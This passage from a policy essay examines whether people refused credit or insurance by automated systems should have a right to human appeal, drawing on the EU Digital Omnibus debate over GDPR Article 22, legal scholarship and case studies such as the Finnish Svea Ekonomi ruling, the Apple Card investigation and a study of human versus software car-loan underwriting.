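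AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban. EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, warned in *Beyond Simplification* that automation could become the default for credit and jobs, and human intervention a formality. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argued in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that if the necessity test depends on how a company has designed its service, a company can justify automation by building a business that depends on it.

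This criticism is a sound reading of the contract exception, but it is less clear how much refused borrowers would lose. The Commission kept the paragraph on the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, and lenders already rely on the contract exception for instant decisions. The larger risk is the one EDRi raises about the quality of review. A bank that automates more decisions will receive more requests for review, and each will get less attention unless the bank hires more reviewers.

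Insurers have good reason to see the proposal as a clarification. A motor insurer that quotes prices online in seconds could in theory have an underwriter work out each quote by hand. If "necessary" is read strictly, that possibility alone could make the automated quote unlawful without the customer's explicit consent, even though few customers would wait two days for a price. The proposal would remove this doubt. It would help life and health insurers less, because Article 22 separately restricts automated decisions that use health data, and a contract is not enough to lift that restriction.

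The member states rejected the rewrite but kept part of its substance. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 from the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present". In April, the presidency said in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) that its new draft preserved the prohibition and its limited exemptions. But the draft also had a recital, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. The May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) more explicitly allowed a company to automate a decision that a human could also have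 taken.

A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear. The April and May drafts would therefore give companies much of what the Commission had proposed on this point, without changing people's rights in the article.

The governments were due to settle their position in late June. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech industry association, reports that the item came off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The Council agreed on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, and attributes Germany's dissatisfaction partly to the lack of an impact assessment. By then the dispute centred on cookies, the definition of personal data and the use of data to train AI. The Society for Computers &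 Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no amendment to the rights in Article 22 among the GDPR changes. That fits the approach of the spring drafts, although a summary could easily omit a change to a recital.

Parliament has not yet adopted a position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from the civil liberties and industry committees in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR part of the package, according to the campaign site behind GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, drawing on the privacy group noyb, reports that most of the centre-right European People's Party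 has leaned towards looser rules, while the centre-left has defended the current ones. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council would follow. The present Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

### Reasons whoever decides

Much of this legal argument is about whether software or a person made the decision. Refused applicants can rarely tell which it was, and the answer may have little to do with whether the refusal was fair. An underwriter who distrusts anyone with a default can miss abuse or illness as completely as a scorecard does. Yet applicants have fewer rights under Article 22 if the underwriter turned them down than if the scorecard did.

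American credit law avoids this problem by requiring lenders to give reasons for every refusal. Under a similar European rule, applicants would not have to prove that a lender "draws strongly" on a score, and a lender could not escape the rule by adding an employee to the process. Reviewers would also have a specific reason to test, since a borrower can answer "recent default" with evidence but can do little with "does not meet our criteria".

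The duty would have drawbacks. Lenders might use stock phrases, and an employee's stated reason may not be the real one. Reasons would also not help the woman in the example unless the lender had to consider her reply. The Consumer Credit Directive requires both an explanation and a review, but only where the assessment involved automated processing. That condition excludes few people in consumer lending. No equivalent directive applies to car and home insurance, and if an employee refuses a customer's claim by hand, none of the EU laws in the table gives the customer a right to a review.

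## The arguments for a human appeal and the objections to them

Human reviews take time and money, so legislators need a reason to create a right to one. The usual reason is that reviewers will correct the software's mistakes. Other reasons concern how an institution should treat a person it refuses or punishes, and these would hold even if reviewers never changed a decision.

### The accuracy argument

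The argument from accuracy has four premises:

1. Automated systems miss extenuating circumstances that should have changed the decision.
2. A person who reviews the case can recognise those circumstances.
3. The people whom the system wronged will appeal.
4. The mistakes that reviewers correct matter more than the new mistakes they make and the cost of the reviews.

If all four are true, institutions should offer a human appeal. Each could fail for different reasons.

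Software can lack a fact and still get the decision right. A credit file may omit the illness behind an old default, but this does no harm if years of steady repayment have already put the borrower above the cut-off, or if people with that excuse default again as often as everyone else. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq adds that many laws fix in advance which facts count. If a benefit goes only to people who earn less than a set amount, software that ignores a good reason for earning more has applied the law correctly.

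To recognise an extenuating circumstance, a reviewer has to establish that the person's account is true and that it bears on the decision. The second premise, that reviewers recognise such circumstances, is false if they see only the file that the software used, if they usually defer to the score, or if they believe a fluent but false account as readily as a true one. It is also false wherever the law forbids them to consider the circumstance.

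Huq expects that whether people appeal will depend more on their money, knowledge and social class than on the merits of their case. He takes up the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got the assistance only after one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq invents a counterpart, Elizabeth Taylor, whom the software refused correctly and who appeals anyway, and he doubts that reviewers can easily tell the two kinds of applicant apart. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the way elites get human attention while other people are left to automated systems, with examples from legal services and content moderation. An appeal that people must ask for could add to that privilege. The woman with the coerced debt would have to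 know that the right exists, collect her evidence and describe the abuse to a stranger at the bank.

The last premise depends on amounts as well as on who is right. The net value of an appeal system is

(correct reversals × gain from each) − (wrong reversals × loss from each) − (appeals × cost of each).

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 refused borrowers had defaulted because of a single illness. On average, a loan to one of those 50 earns the lender €160, while a loan to one of the other 950 loses about €430. Suppose that 25 of the 50 appeal, along with 100 of the others. A good reviewer approves 20 of the 25 and, by mistake, 5 of the 100. The lender gains €3,200 and loses €2,150, which leaves €1,050 to pay for 125 reviews. That is €8.40 per review, enough for a few minutes of an underwriter's time.

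If a review costs €40, the lender ends up €3,950 worse off, even though the reviewer was right in 115 of 125 cases. The appeal might still be worthwhile overall if the loans were worth about €200 each to the 20 people correctly approved, but the lender would have no commercial reason to offer it. Of the 50, 30 would still have no loan, mostly because they never appealed.

### A right to a better machine

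Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", at least for tasks that suit software. He is writing about governments, which use such tools for bail and welfare, but most of his reasoning applies to banks and insurers too. He argues that software will often make fewer mistakes overall than people on tasks both can perform, so a human reviewer may add more errors than they remove. He also rejects a cheaper version in which only people who narrowly missed the threshold could appeal, because undeserving applicants would still appeal and some would win.

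His other objection is that if the software lacks an important fact, the institution should add it to the data for everybody. Correcting one person at a time leaves the flaw in place and may delay the repair by making the system look tolerable. He accepts that Catherine Taylor suffered from an error, but thinks the better question is whether the system that judged her was flawed. Even criminal courts, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt, know that they will sometimes convict the innocent.

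This is persuasive for common circumstances that someone can record, such as whether a debt was medical. It is much weaker for rare ones, which, like Meehl's broken leg, give a modeller too few cases to learn from. The substitute right also may not help the woman with the coerced debt. By Huq's basic definition, a tool is well calibrated if it does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards. The bank's scorecard could do both and still refuse her.

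Appeals can also help improve a system by revealing its faults. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, argue that individual challenges are a valuable way to discover systemic errors. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* agrees and adds that finding these errors can save money in the long run. For example, if 40 borrowers from one flooded town appeal in the same month, the lender learns that its disaster codes are missing. Huq himself accepts that individual reviews, alongside audits, might help diagnose problems.

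In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. A lender with a fixed budget, however, has to choose between hearing appeals and testing its scorecard, because an analyst can't spend the same hour on both.

### Weighing stakes, error and cost

American constitutional law has a standard method for deciding how much procedure a person is due. It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after considering written evidence, without first hearing him in person. The US Supreme Court weighed three things:

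- the private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far the extra procedure would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the extra procedure would take.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, holding that a hearing after the benefits had stopped was enough, partly because medical reports lend themselves to review on paper. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before New York City could end a man's welfare payments, since a person on welfare may have nothing to live on while he waits. The Court also required in *Goldberg* that the opportunity to be heard suit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard", as quoted in *Contestability and Law*, a set of slides on the case law. An online form with a 200-word limit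 might fail that standard for someone who reads poorly.

Courts don't put numbers into the three-part test, but a numerical example shows how its parts interact. If an appeal costs €40 per case and lowers the chance of a wrong decision by two percentage points, it is worth having when a wrong decision does more than €2,000 of harm (40 ÷ 0.02). A refused phone contract would rarely do that much harm, but a refused cancer treatment or an extra year in prison would do far more. An appeal to a reviewer of modest skill can therefore be well worth having when the stakes are high, even if the same reviewer would be a waste of money for minor decisions.

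The test binds governments, not private lenders, but legislators can borrow its reasoning. By comparison, the "commercially reasonable" condition in Colorado's new law emphasizes the cost of a review and does not address the stakes.

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected in 1976 that the Court had treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. By that standard, a hearing that never changes an outcome has no value, however much it means to the person heard. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) goes further and rejects the weighing itself when basic rights are at stake. It argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up such rights, even if they would be better off according to a utilitarian calculation.

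### Being heard as an individual

A scorecard rates each person by what similar people did. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, the computer scientist Reuben Binns (2022) contrasts this with individual justice, which requires that each case be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully achieve this. His argument does not depend on reviewers being more accurate. A reviewer could give an applicant individual justice and still refuse the loan.

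*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) supports a related right with an example from lending. One scoring rule may favour applicants with families while another ignores family status, so the same person can pass at one lender and fail at another. A refusal therefore depends partly on which rule the lender chose.

The obvious objection is that people generalise too. An underwriter who trusts the woman because she has left her abusive partner is relying on a belief about how such borrowers usually behave. Huq notes that software can take in facts about an individual, that human judges often rely on generalisations, and that governments insult nobody by basing seat-belt laws on population data. But he recognises a difference between predicting what someone will do and establishing what happened.

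He explains it with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out of the room, can guess that the screen is blue. A friend who looks at it has a better kind of evidence, because she would have seen something else if the screen had been another colour. In the same way, a bank statement showing that the loan money went straight to the woman's partner is evidence about her, because the statement would probably look different if the loan had been an ordinary one. The fact that 3% of UK adults have experienced coerced debt is not evidence about her in this sense. Huq doubts that this distinction supports a general right to a human decision, since most official uses of such software are predictions. But many extenuating circumstances are disputed facts about the past, and the distinction gives the demand for individual treatment a workable meaning, which is that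 somebody should look at the evidence about this person before making any prediction.

Individual attention makes decisions less consistent. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree. Two reviewers might hear the woman's story on the same day and disagree, and she would have no control over which of them she got. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, collect similar complaints about judges, whose decisions may depend on how tired they are, when they last ate or how attractive the defendant is. Binns acknowledges that reconciling his own view with consistency is a challenge, and worries that institutions will apply human judgment unevenly, so that only some people get individual justice.

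Huq offers American sentencing as a warning. He treats the federal sentencing guidelines, a grid that turns the offence and the criminal record into a range of months, as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the grid advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from it. Research by Crystal Yang, which Huq cites, found that differences between judges' sentences then doubled, and that a defendant could get a sentence six months longer by being assigned a harsh judge.

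Anyone who wants mitigation should hope for some variation in sentences, because judges who notice facts that the grid omits will sentence less uniformly. Huq considers whether such facts explain the variation and doubts it. He has a point, since a difference that depends on which judge a defendant draws is hard to attribute to the defendant's circumstances. The scorecard's consistency has a different flaw, which is that it always gives the same points to a woman whose partner coerced her and a man who borrowed recklessly. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the inference from "human judgment is deeply flawed" to "machines will be an improvement", arguing that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

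An institution can reduce noise by giving its reviewers written criteria or by having two of them hear each case. Two reviewers cost twice as much, and if the criteria are detailed enough to settle every case, the reviewer is only applying another scorecard.

Huq also questions whether a hearing protects dignity. A rushed official may humiliate a claimant by discussing her failings in public, while a machine won't show her contempt. This is a good reason not to force anyone to face a human decision-maker, but a weaker objection to an appeal, because people who prefer the privacy of an automated decision don't have to appeal.

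### Judgment by someone who could stand in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, think the accuracy argument "will wear thin as technology evolves", so they look for a reason to keep human judges that would still hold if software improved. They argue for what they call role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be subject to decisions of that kind. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that he or she could one day be the defendant, a risk that software does not face.

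Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves other ends, which an AI judge might achieve without it. For example, if judges' own exposure to the law matters because it restrains those who might otherwise be cruel, an AI judge with no tendency toward cruelty may not need that restraint.

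*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that mercy comes more easily when the person deciding could change places with the person judged, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. Huq had already objected to basing a right on mercy, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. But a prisoner can have a right to ask for mercy without a right to receive it, just as he may petition for a pardon that the governor is free to refuse. If only a person can show mercy, the right to ask for it must include access to a person who can grant it.

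The argument is strongest in criminal courts, where citizens judge each other in the name of the public. A bank that refuses a car loan is not acting for the public. Its underwriter may well have been refused credit herself, and that may make her kinder, but the bank did not hire her to be lenient. Even in court, the judge's risk of being in the defendant's position can be theoretical. A well-paid judge from a quiet suburb could in principle be tried for selling drugs on a street corner, but neither she nor the defendant expects that to happen.

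### Someone who must answer for the outcome

An applicant refused by an automated system may find, as the borrower in the SCHUFA case did, that neither the credit bureau nor the lender will fully explain the refusal. An appeal gives the applicant a specific person who has to make a decision and defend it.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron developed this concern for government agencies in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers who turn regulations into code make choices that affect thousands of people, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule or the hearing that normally precedes an individual decision. She proposed, among other remedies, that hearing officers be required to explain in detail why they had relied on the software. Kaminski and Urban likewise model their right to contest on due process. A reviewer's written reasons give the applicant something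 specific to take to a regulator or a court.

But a signature does not guarantee that anybody has thought about the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in rulings on unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A referee would review the recommendation and, if they agreed, sign it. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would have a named official, but that official could hardly have read a long transcript in five minutes. Worse, the referee might take the blame for errors in a system they neither designed nor had time to check.

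In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed at all of its purposes, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He proposes involving people "before, after, and above the loop", along with other legal means of contesting automated decisions. An appeal involves a person after the decision, so his criticism is a stronger objection to token supervision than to a review by someone with the time and power to change the result.

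### Real reviewers and ideal ones

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that AI in sentencing should be compared with courts as they are, not with an ideal that no court has reached. Defenders of human judgment tend to picture a patient, open-minded reviewer with plenty of time, but real courts are slow, overloaded and often biased. Compared with them, software with serious faults might still be an improvement.

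*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book as Chiao's, accepts that gradual improvement is worth having but points out that calling a change an improvement assumes a goal. Suppose a court adopts software that makes sentences more uniform but the reasons for them harder to follow. Someone who cares most about equal treatment will call that an improvement, but someone who thinks defendants are owed an explanation will not, so comparing the old court with the new one cannot settle whether it is. The chapter's own test is whether human or AI judges are better able to make a legitimate sentencing decision.

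Chiao's demand is still useful, and it applies to both sides. A well-calibrated machine is an ideal too, and Huq concedes that many of the tools governments now use are highly flawed. The fair comparison is between the software an institution runs and the same software with the reviewers it would actually hire, with the workload they would have.

### What people think of human and machine judges

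If being heard matters partly because people want it, their attitudes are evidence. But most of the available experiments concern who should make the initial decision rather than whether people want an appeal afterwards.

Studies of how people view human and automated decisions have conflicting results. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) review several in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*. In one, participants thought a human judge's decisions were procedurally fairer than a robot's in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. In another, about divorce, they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to bring their case to one. But 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts' decisions in important legal matters. In an earlier experiment by Watamura, people trusted a robot judge as much as a human one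 when the robot showed empathy.

Watamura and colleagues then tested whether mitigation makes people favour the human. They ran two online experiments in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help choose the sentence. The experiments had 1,735 and 1,731 participants, but about half failed a check on whether they had read the case properly, leaving 787 and 860 for the main analysis. In the first, participants read about a woman who strangled her husband in his sleep. In one version he was violent, and in the other she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die or because he resented pressure to move out.

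Every participant was told that a judge and an AI disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). Mitigating circumstances lowered the average rating from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second. It made no significant difference whether the judge or the AI recommended prison, with or without mitigating circumstances.

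The researchers had expected people to side with the judge in the sympathetic cases. But they told participants that the judge and the AI had the same information about mitigating circumstances, which removed the main worry behind human appeals, that an automated system will miss such circumstances. And because the judge and the AI always disagreed, people who gave both equal weight would give the same average answers as people who ignored both.

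Other evidence is more limited. Grolleau and colleagues asked 209 people, recruited by students among their friends, relatives and classmates, about punishments for leaving dog mess on the road and for setting fire to dry grass. In the dog case, participants rated an identical punishment as about equally fair whether it came from a judge or an AI. A team including Gadiraju and Bozzon, of Delft University of Technology, interviewed 21 citizens about contesting a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, to learn what information and procedures people need to mount a challenge. So few interviews can reveal a need, but they cannot show how widely the public shares it.

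Attitudes may also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people could come to demand decisions by AI, and Huq thinks today's wish for a human listener may look quaint to the next generation. Such a change would weaken the argument that hearings comfort the people heard. It would have less effect on the argument that a named official should answer for the decision, since an institution can evade responsibility even when its customers are content.

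## Missed circumstances in credit decisions

The accuracy argument for appeals assumes that automated systems miss facts that should have changed the decision. To measure how often this happens in lending, a researcher would have to sample refused applicants, find out what the lender did not know about each one, and judge whether it should have changed the decision. None of the studies discussed below did this. Lenders cannot easily find these mistakes in their own records either, because they never learn whether someone they refused would have repaid. The evidence comes instead from lenders' rules, errors in credit files, individual complaints, and comparisons between loans approved by people and loans approved by software.

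### Fannie Mae's rule on extenuating circumstances

Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company, buys mortgages from American lenders, which follow its rules so that they can sell it their loans. Someone who has gone bankrupt or lost a home to foreclosure normally waits years for a mortgage that Fannie Mae will buy. The wait is shorter if extenuating circumstances caused the event. Fannie Mae's *Extenuating Circumstances for Derogatory Credit* (2014) defines these as nonrecurring events beyond the borrower's control that lead to a sudden, large and lasting fall in income, or to a catastrophic rise in what the borrower has to pay.

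Under this definition, borrowers must be both likely to repay and not to blame for their past difficulties, which excludes people who meet only one condition. A man who lost his house after a reckless business venture may be a good risk now that he has a secure salary, but he chose the venture. A woman with a relapsing illness is not to blame for it, but her income could fall again.

A borrower who claims extenuating circumstances has to prove them. She needs documents that confirm the event, such as a divorce decree, medical bills or a layoff notice, and others that show why she could not resolve the problems it caused, such as insurance papers or tax returns. She must also explain in writing how the documents are relevant and show that she had no reasonable alternative to defaulting.

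Fannie Mae's *Significant Derogatory Credit Events* (2019) sets the waiting periods:

| Event | Normal wait | Wait with extenuating circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 7 or 11 bankruptcy | 4 years | 2 years |
| Chapter 13 bankruptcy (a repayment plan), completed | 2 years | 2 years |
| Chapter 13 bankruptcy, dismissed before completion | 4 years | 2 years |
| More than one bankruptcy in seven years | 5 years | 3 years |
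| Foreclosure | 7 years | 3 years |
| Sale or surrender of the home to avoid foreclosure, or a mortgage the lender wrote off | 4 years | 2 years |

Borrowers who prove extenuating circumstances still face restrictions. A borrower who uses the shorter wait after a foreclosure can borrow at most 90% of the home's value, and cannot buy a second home until the full seven years have passed. She must also have rebuilt a conventional credit record. Fannie Mae does not accept a file with little credit history, so someone who avoided all borrowing after a bankruptcy may not qualify.

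Most of these loans pass through Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's automated underwriting software. According to Fannie Mae's *DU Credit Report Analysis* (2025), the software cannot identify whether extenuating circumstances caused a bankruptcy or foreclosure. It marks the loan ineligible if the event is too recent. A lender that has verified the borrower's explanation can then resubmit the application with a code that makes the software disregard the bankruptcy or foreclosure when determining eligibility.

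A person finds and checks the extenuating circumstance before the software acts on it, so it can be missed if nobody at the lender asks. Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2015), which covers applications that the software does not approve, tells lenders to look for information outside the data and to investigate whether extenuating circumstances lay behind serious credit problems. The lender can also underwrite the mortgage manually. But Fannie Mae's *Erroneous Credit Report Data* (2015) warns that loans underwritten manually after a credit-file error do not get the limited waiver of guarantees that comes with the software's approval. The lender therefore takes on more legal risk by underwriting such a loan manually.

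Fannie Mae predicts in a fact sheet that "many borrowers" will qualify for the shorter wait, but gives no number. Its reason is that creditors often require extenuating circumstances before they agree to a sale that avoids foreclosure. The rule would not help the woman with the coerced debt, because her single default was neither a bankruptcy nor a foreclosure.

### Wrong entries and thin files

Errors in credit files are easier to count than explanations missing from them. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, reported to Congress in 2012 on 1,001 people who had checked their files at the three national credit bureaus. About 26% found at least one error that could have affected their score, and 21% had an entry changed after disputing it. Scores then changed for 13%, and about 5% saw their score rise enough that they might have been paying too much for credit.

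These percentages cover only entries that were wrong. They don't measure how often accurate entries had a good explanation, and the study would have counted the woman with the coerced debt as having an accurate file.

Thin files cause a different problem, which can arise even when everything in them is correct. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two groups will default. People in the first group have long files, so a score can divide them into two halves with default risks of 2% and 18%. The second group contains the same mixture of people, but their files are so thin that the score puts everyone at 10%. A lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 8% accepts half of the first group and nobody from the second. The score is correct on average for the second group, but the lender refuses all the low-risk people in that group.

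In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that American credit scores were less informative about default for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files contained less data rather than because the scoring models fitted them badly. A better model built on the same files would therefore help little. Lenders need more data about these applicants, which a reviewer could collect in an individual case or the lender could collect from everyone.

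Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* explains that its underwriting software can take account of rent payments for some applicants, including those with a limited credit history or no score. The applicant must have rented for at least 12 months at $300 a month or more, and the payments can only help. Huq prefers this kind of repair to individual appeals. It suits rent because rent payments appear in bank records in a standard form, whereas a former partner's threats do not.

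Sometimes the law keeps relevant information out of the model. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lending platform. The platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers, so loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups. The researchers showed that adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, but fair-lending law leads lenders to exclude them. Being a woman is not an extenuating circumstance, but it is likewise a fact outside the model that would have made the estimate more favourable. An appeal would be a poor remedy, because no individual woman could have known that the model overstated her risk, and the reviewer would also have been barred from considering her gender.

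### The Finnish ruling on group statistics

In July 2015 Svea Ekonomi, a finance company operating in Finland, refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that because he had no record of missed payments, an outside scoring service rated him on his age, gender, first language and place of residence. The service gave each group points according to how common bad credit records were among its members. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish.

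Svea Ekonomi had not asked about the applicant's income. When he asked for the reason for its decision, the company first replied that it did not have to give one. It later explained that such scores do not consider the individual applicant's creditworthiness, and agreed that this might seem unfair to him.

He took the case to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and then brought it before the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In March 2018 the tribunal found multiple discrimination and prohibited the practice, backing the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, quote the tribunal's view that a lender must examine "an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets". A lender could not base its assessment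 solely on models of how other people behave. The company did not appeal, so the decision is final.

The company missed the man's ordinary financial position, which is more basic than an extenuating circumstance. He had no bad record to explain, and the company could have learned about his finances by adding a question to the form. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that the credit was tied to a single online purchase, which made detailed checks difficult, so the burden of asking was probably a factor. The tribunal did not need to find that he could afford the loan, and the ruling does not establish that he would have been approved after a fuller assessment.

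The ruling does not ban scoring either. FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, later reminded banks that they may generally use statistical methods to complement verified information about a customer's finances. The tribunal did rule out any use of gender, but in the audit by Coots and colleagues, leaving gender out made the model less accurate for women. A legislator who wants both accurate scores and equal treatment has to decide which to prioritize.

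In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Finnish ombudsman said it believed that other creditors also scored people without individually assessing their solvency. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reported on another applicant's complaint against Svea Ekonomi, about a fixed upper age limit. The data protection ombudsman found that the company's automatic process had not taken that applicant's financial position into account either. Eight years after the tribunal's ruling, FIN-FSA's *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) reported that some lenders had still not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law. These findings suggest that the man's case was not isolated, but they do not show how common such cases are.

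### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that something similar had happened to him and his wife. Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, required customers to hold the card for six months before they could challenge its terms. Within days the bank reviewed both couples' files, raised the wives' limits to match their husbands', and abolished the waiting period.

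The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and concluded that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. For each person who complained to the department, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as income, debts or missed payments. Many of the couples involved assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. But the bank assessed each spouse separately, and often only one was named on the mortgage or had several credit cards.

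The large sample is enough to answer the question about discrimination, but it cannot reveal missed circumstances, because this kind of analysis compares people with similar recorded characteristics. If a woman had spent 20 years helping to pay a mortgage in her husband's name, her own file might not show it, and the analysis would match her with people whose files were equally short.

It is also unclear why the bank raised the two limits. It may have found something in the files that the model had undervalued, or it may have wanted to end the bad publicity. The department did not find that the original limits were mistakes, but it criticised the six-month wait and noted that the bank had shown it could review terms much sooner. American law required an explanation only when a lender refused credit, so a customer with a puzzlingly low limit had neither an explanation nor a prompt review.

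In June 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced a programme that gave some rejected applicants a list of steps, such as paying on time and reducing card debt, and promised them a card if they completed the steps. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. This is algorithmic recourse, in which applicants change their circumstances to get a different decision, so those approvals are not reversals of mistaken refusals.

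The report also gives reasons for caution about returning to human judgment. Before the 1970s, American credit managers openly relied on intuition and commonly required women to find a male co-signer. In the year before the report, the department's examiners found improper practices at other lenders, including giving too much discretion to the staff who assessed applications.

### Human and automated underwriting of car loans

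The largest direct comparison of people and software comes from an American company that finances car purchases, mostly for borrowers with poor credit. From 2013 it assigned each application at random to a human underwriter or to software that could do all of the underwriting. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

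Those percentages are relative. In a 2021 presentation of the study, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams reported that the human underwriters' loans earned an average profit of 26.4% of the sum invested, and the software's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The default rate was about 23.5% for the human underwriters and 1.6 points lower for the software. The software also charged interest rates about 0.44 points higher, so part of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more interest.

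The human underwriters in this experiment sometimes had facts that the software lacked. An early draft, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's *Human vs. Machine* (2020), mentions that car dealers sometimes gave the underwriter additional information that helped a buyer get credit. On average, this did not make up for the humans' disadvantages. Underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and the software's lead grew as the loans became riskier and more complex. That counts against the common belief that people are most useful in difficult cases.

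But the researchers measured complexity by how far a statistical forecast of default was likely to be wrong. A loan could count as complex because the borrower had a low income and a messy credit history, with no special explanation for either. The study did not pick out borrowers who had recovered from an illness, or compare how the two kinds of underwriter treated them.

The underwriters also had a reason to offer generous terms, because they earned commission and had to outbid other lenders for each loan. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and the human underwriters approved an unusual number of risky loans just under that threshold. Within three years, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. A reviewer on a fixed salary who hears appeals would not have the same incentive,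 although her employer might press her to uphold refusals.

The study's most important limitation is that it has no repayment records for applicants who got no loan. Only about 140,000 of some 2 million applications, or 7%, led to loans. The rest ended in a refusal, a lost auction or a sale that fell through. If the software refused someone because it had no information about her illness, and a human underwriter would have approved her, she would not appear among the software's loans. The experiment is strong evidence that replacing human underwriters with software can improve a lender's results, but it does much less to show whether a second look at the refusals would find good borrowers.

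Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, estimated that automated scoring raised profits at a large car finance company by roughly $1,000 per loan. The gain came partly from screening out high-risk borrowers and partly from lending more generously to low-risk ones.

### When underwriters know more than the model

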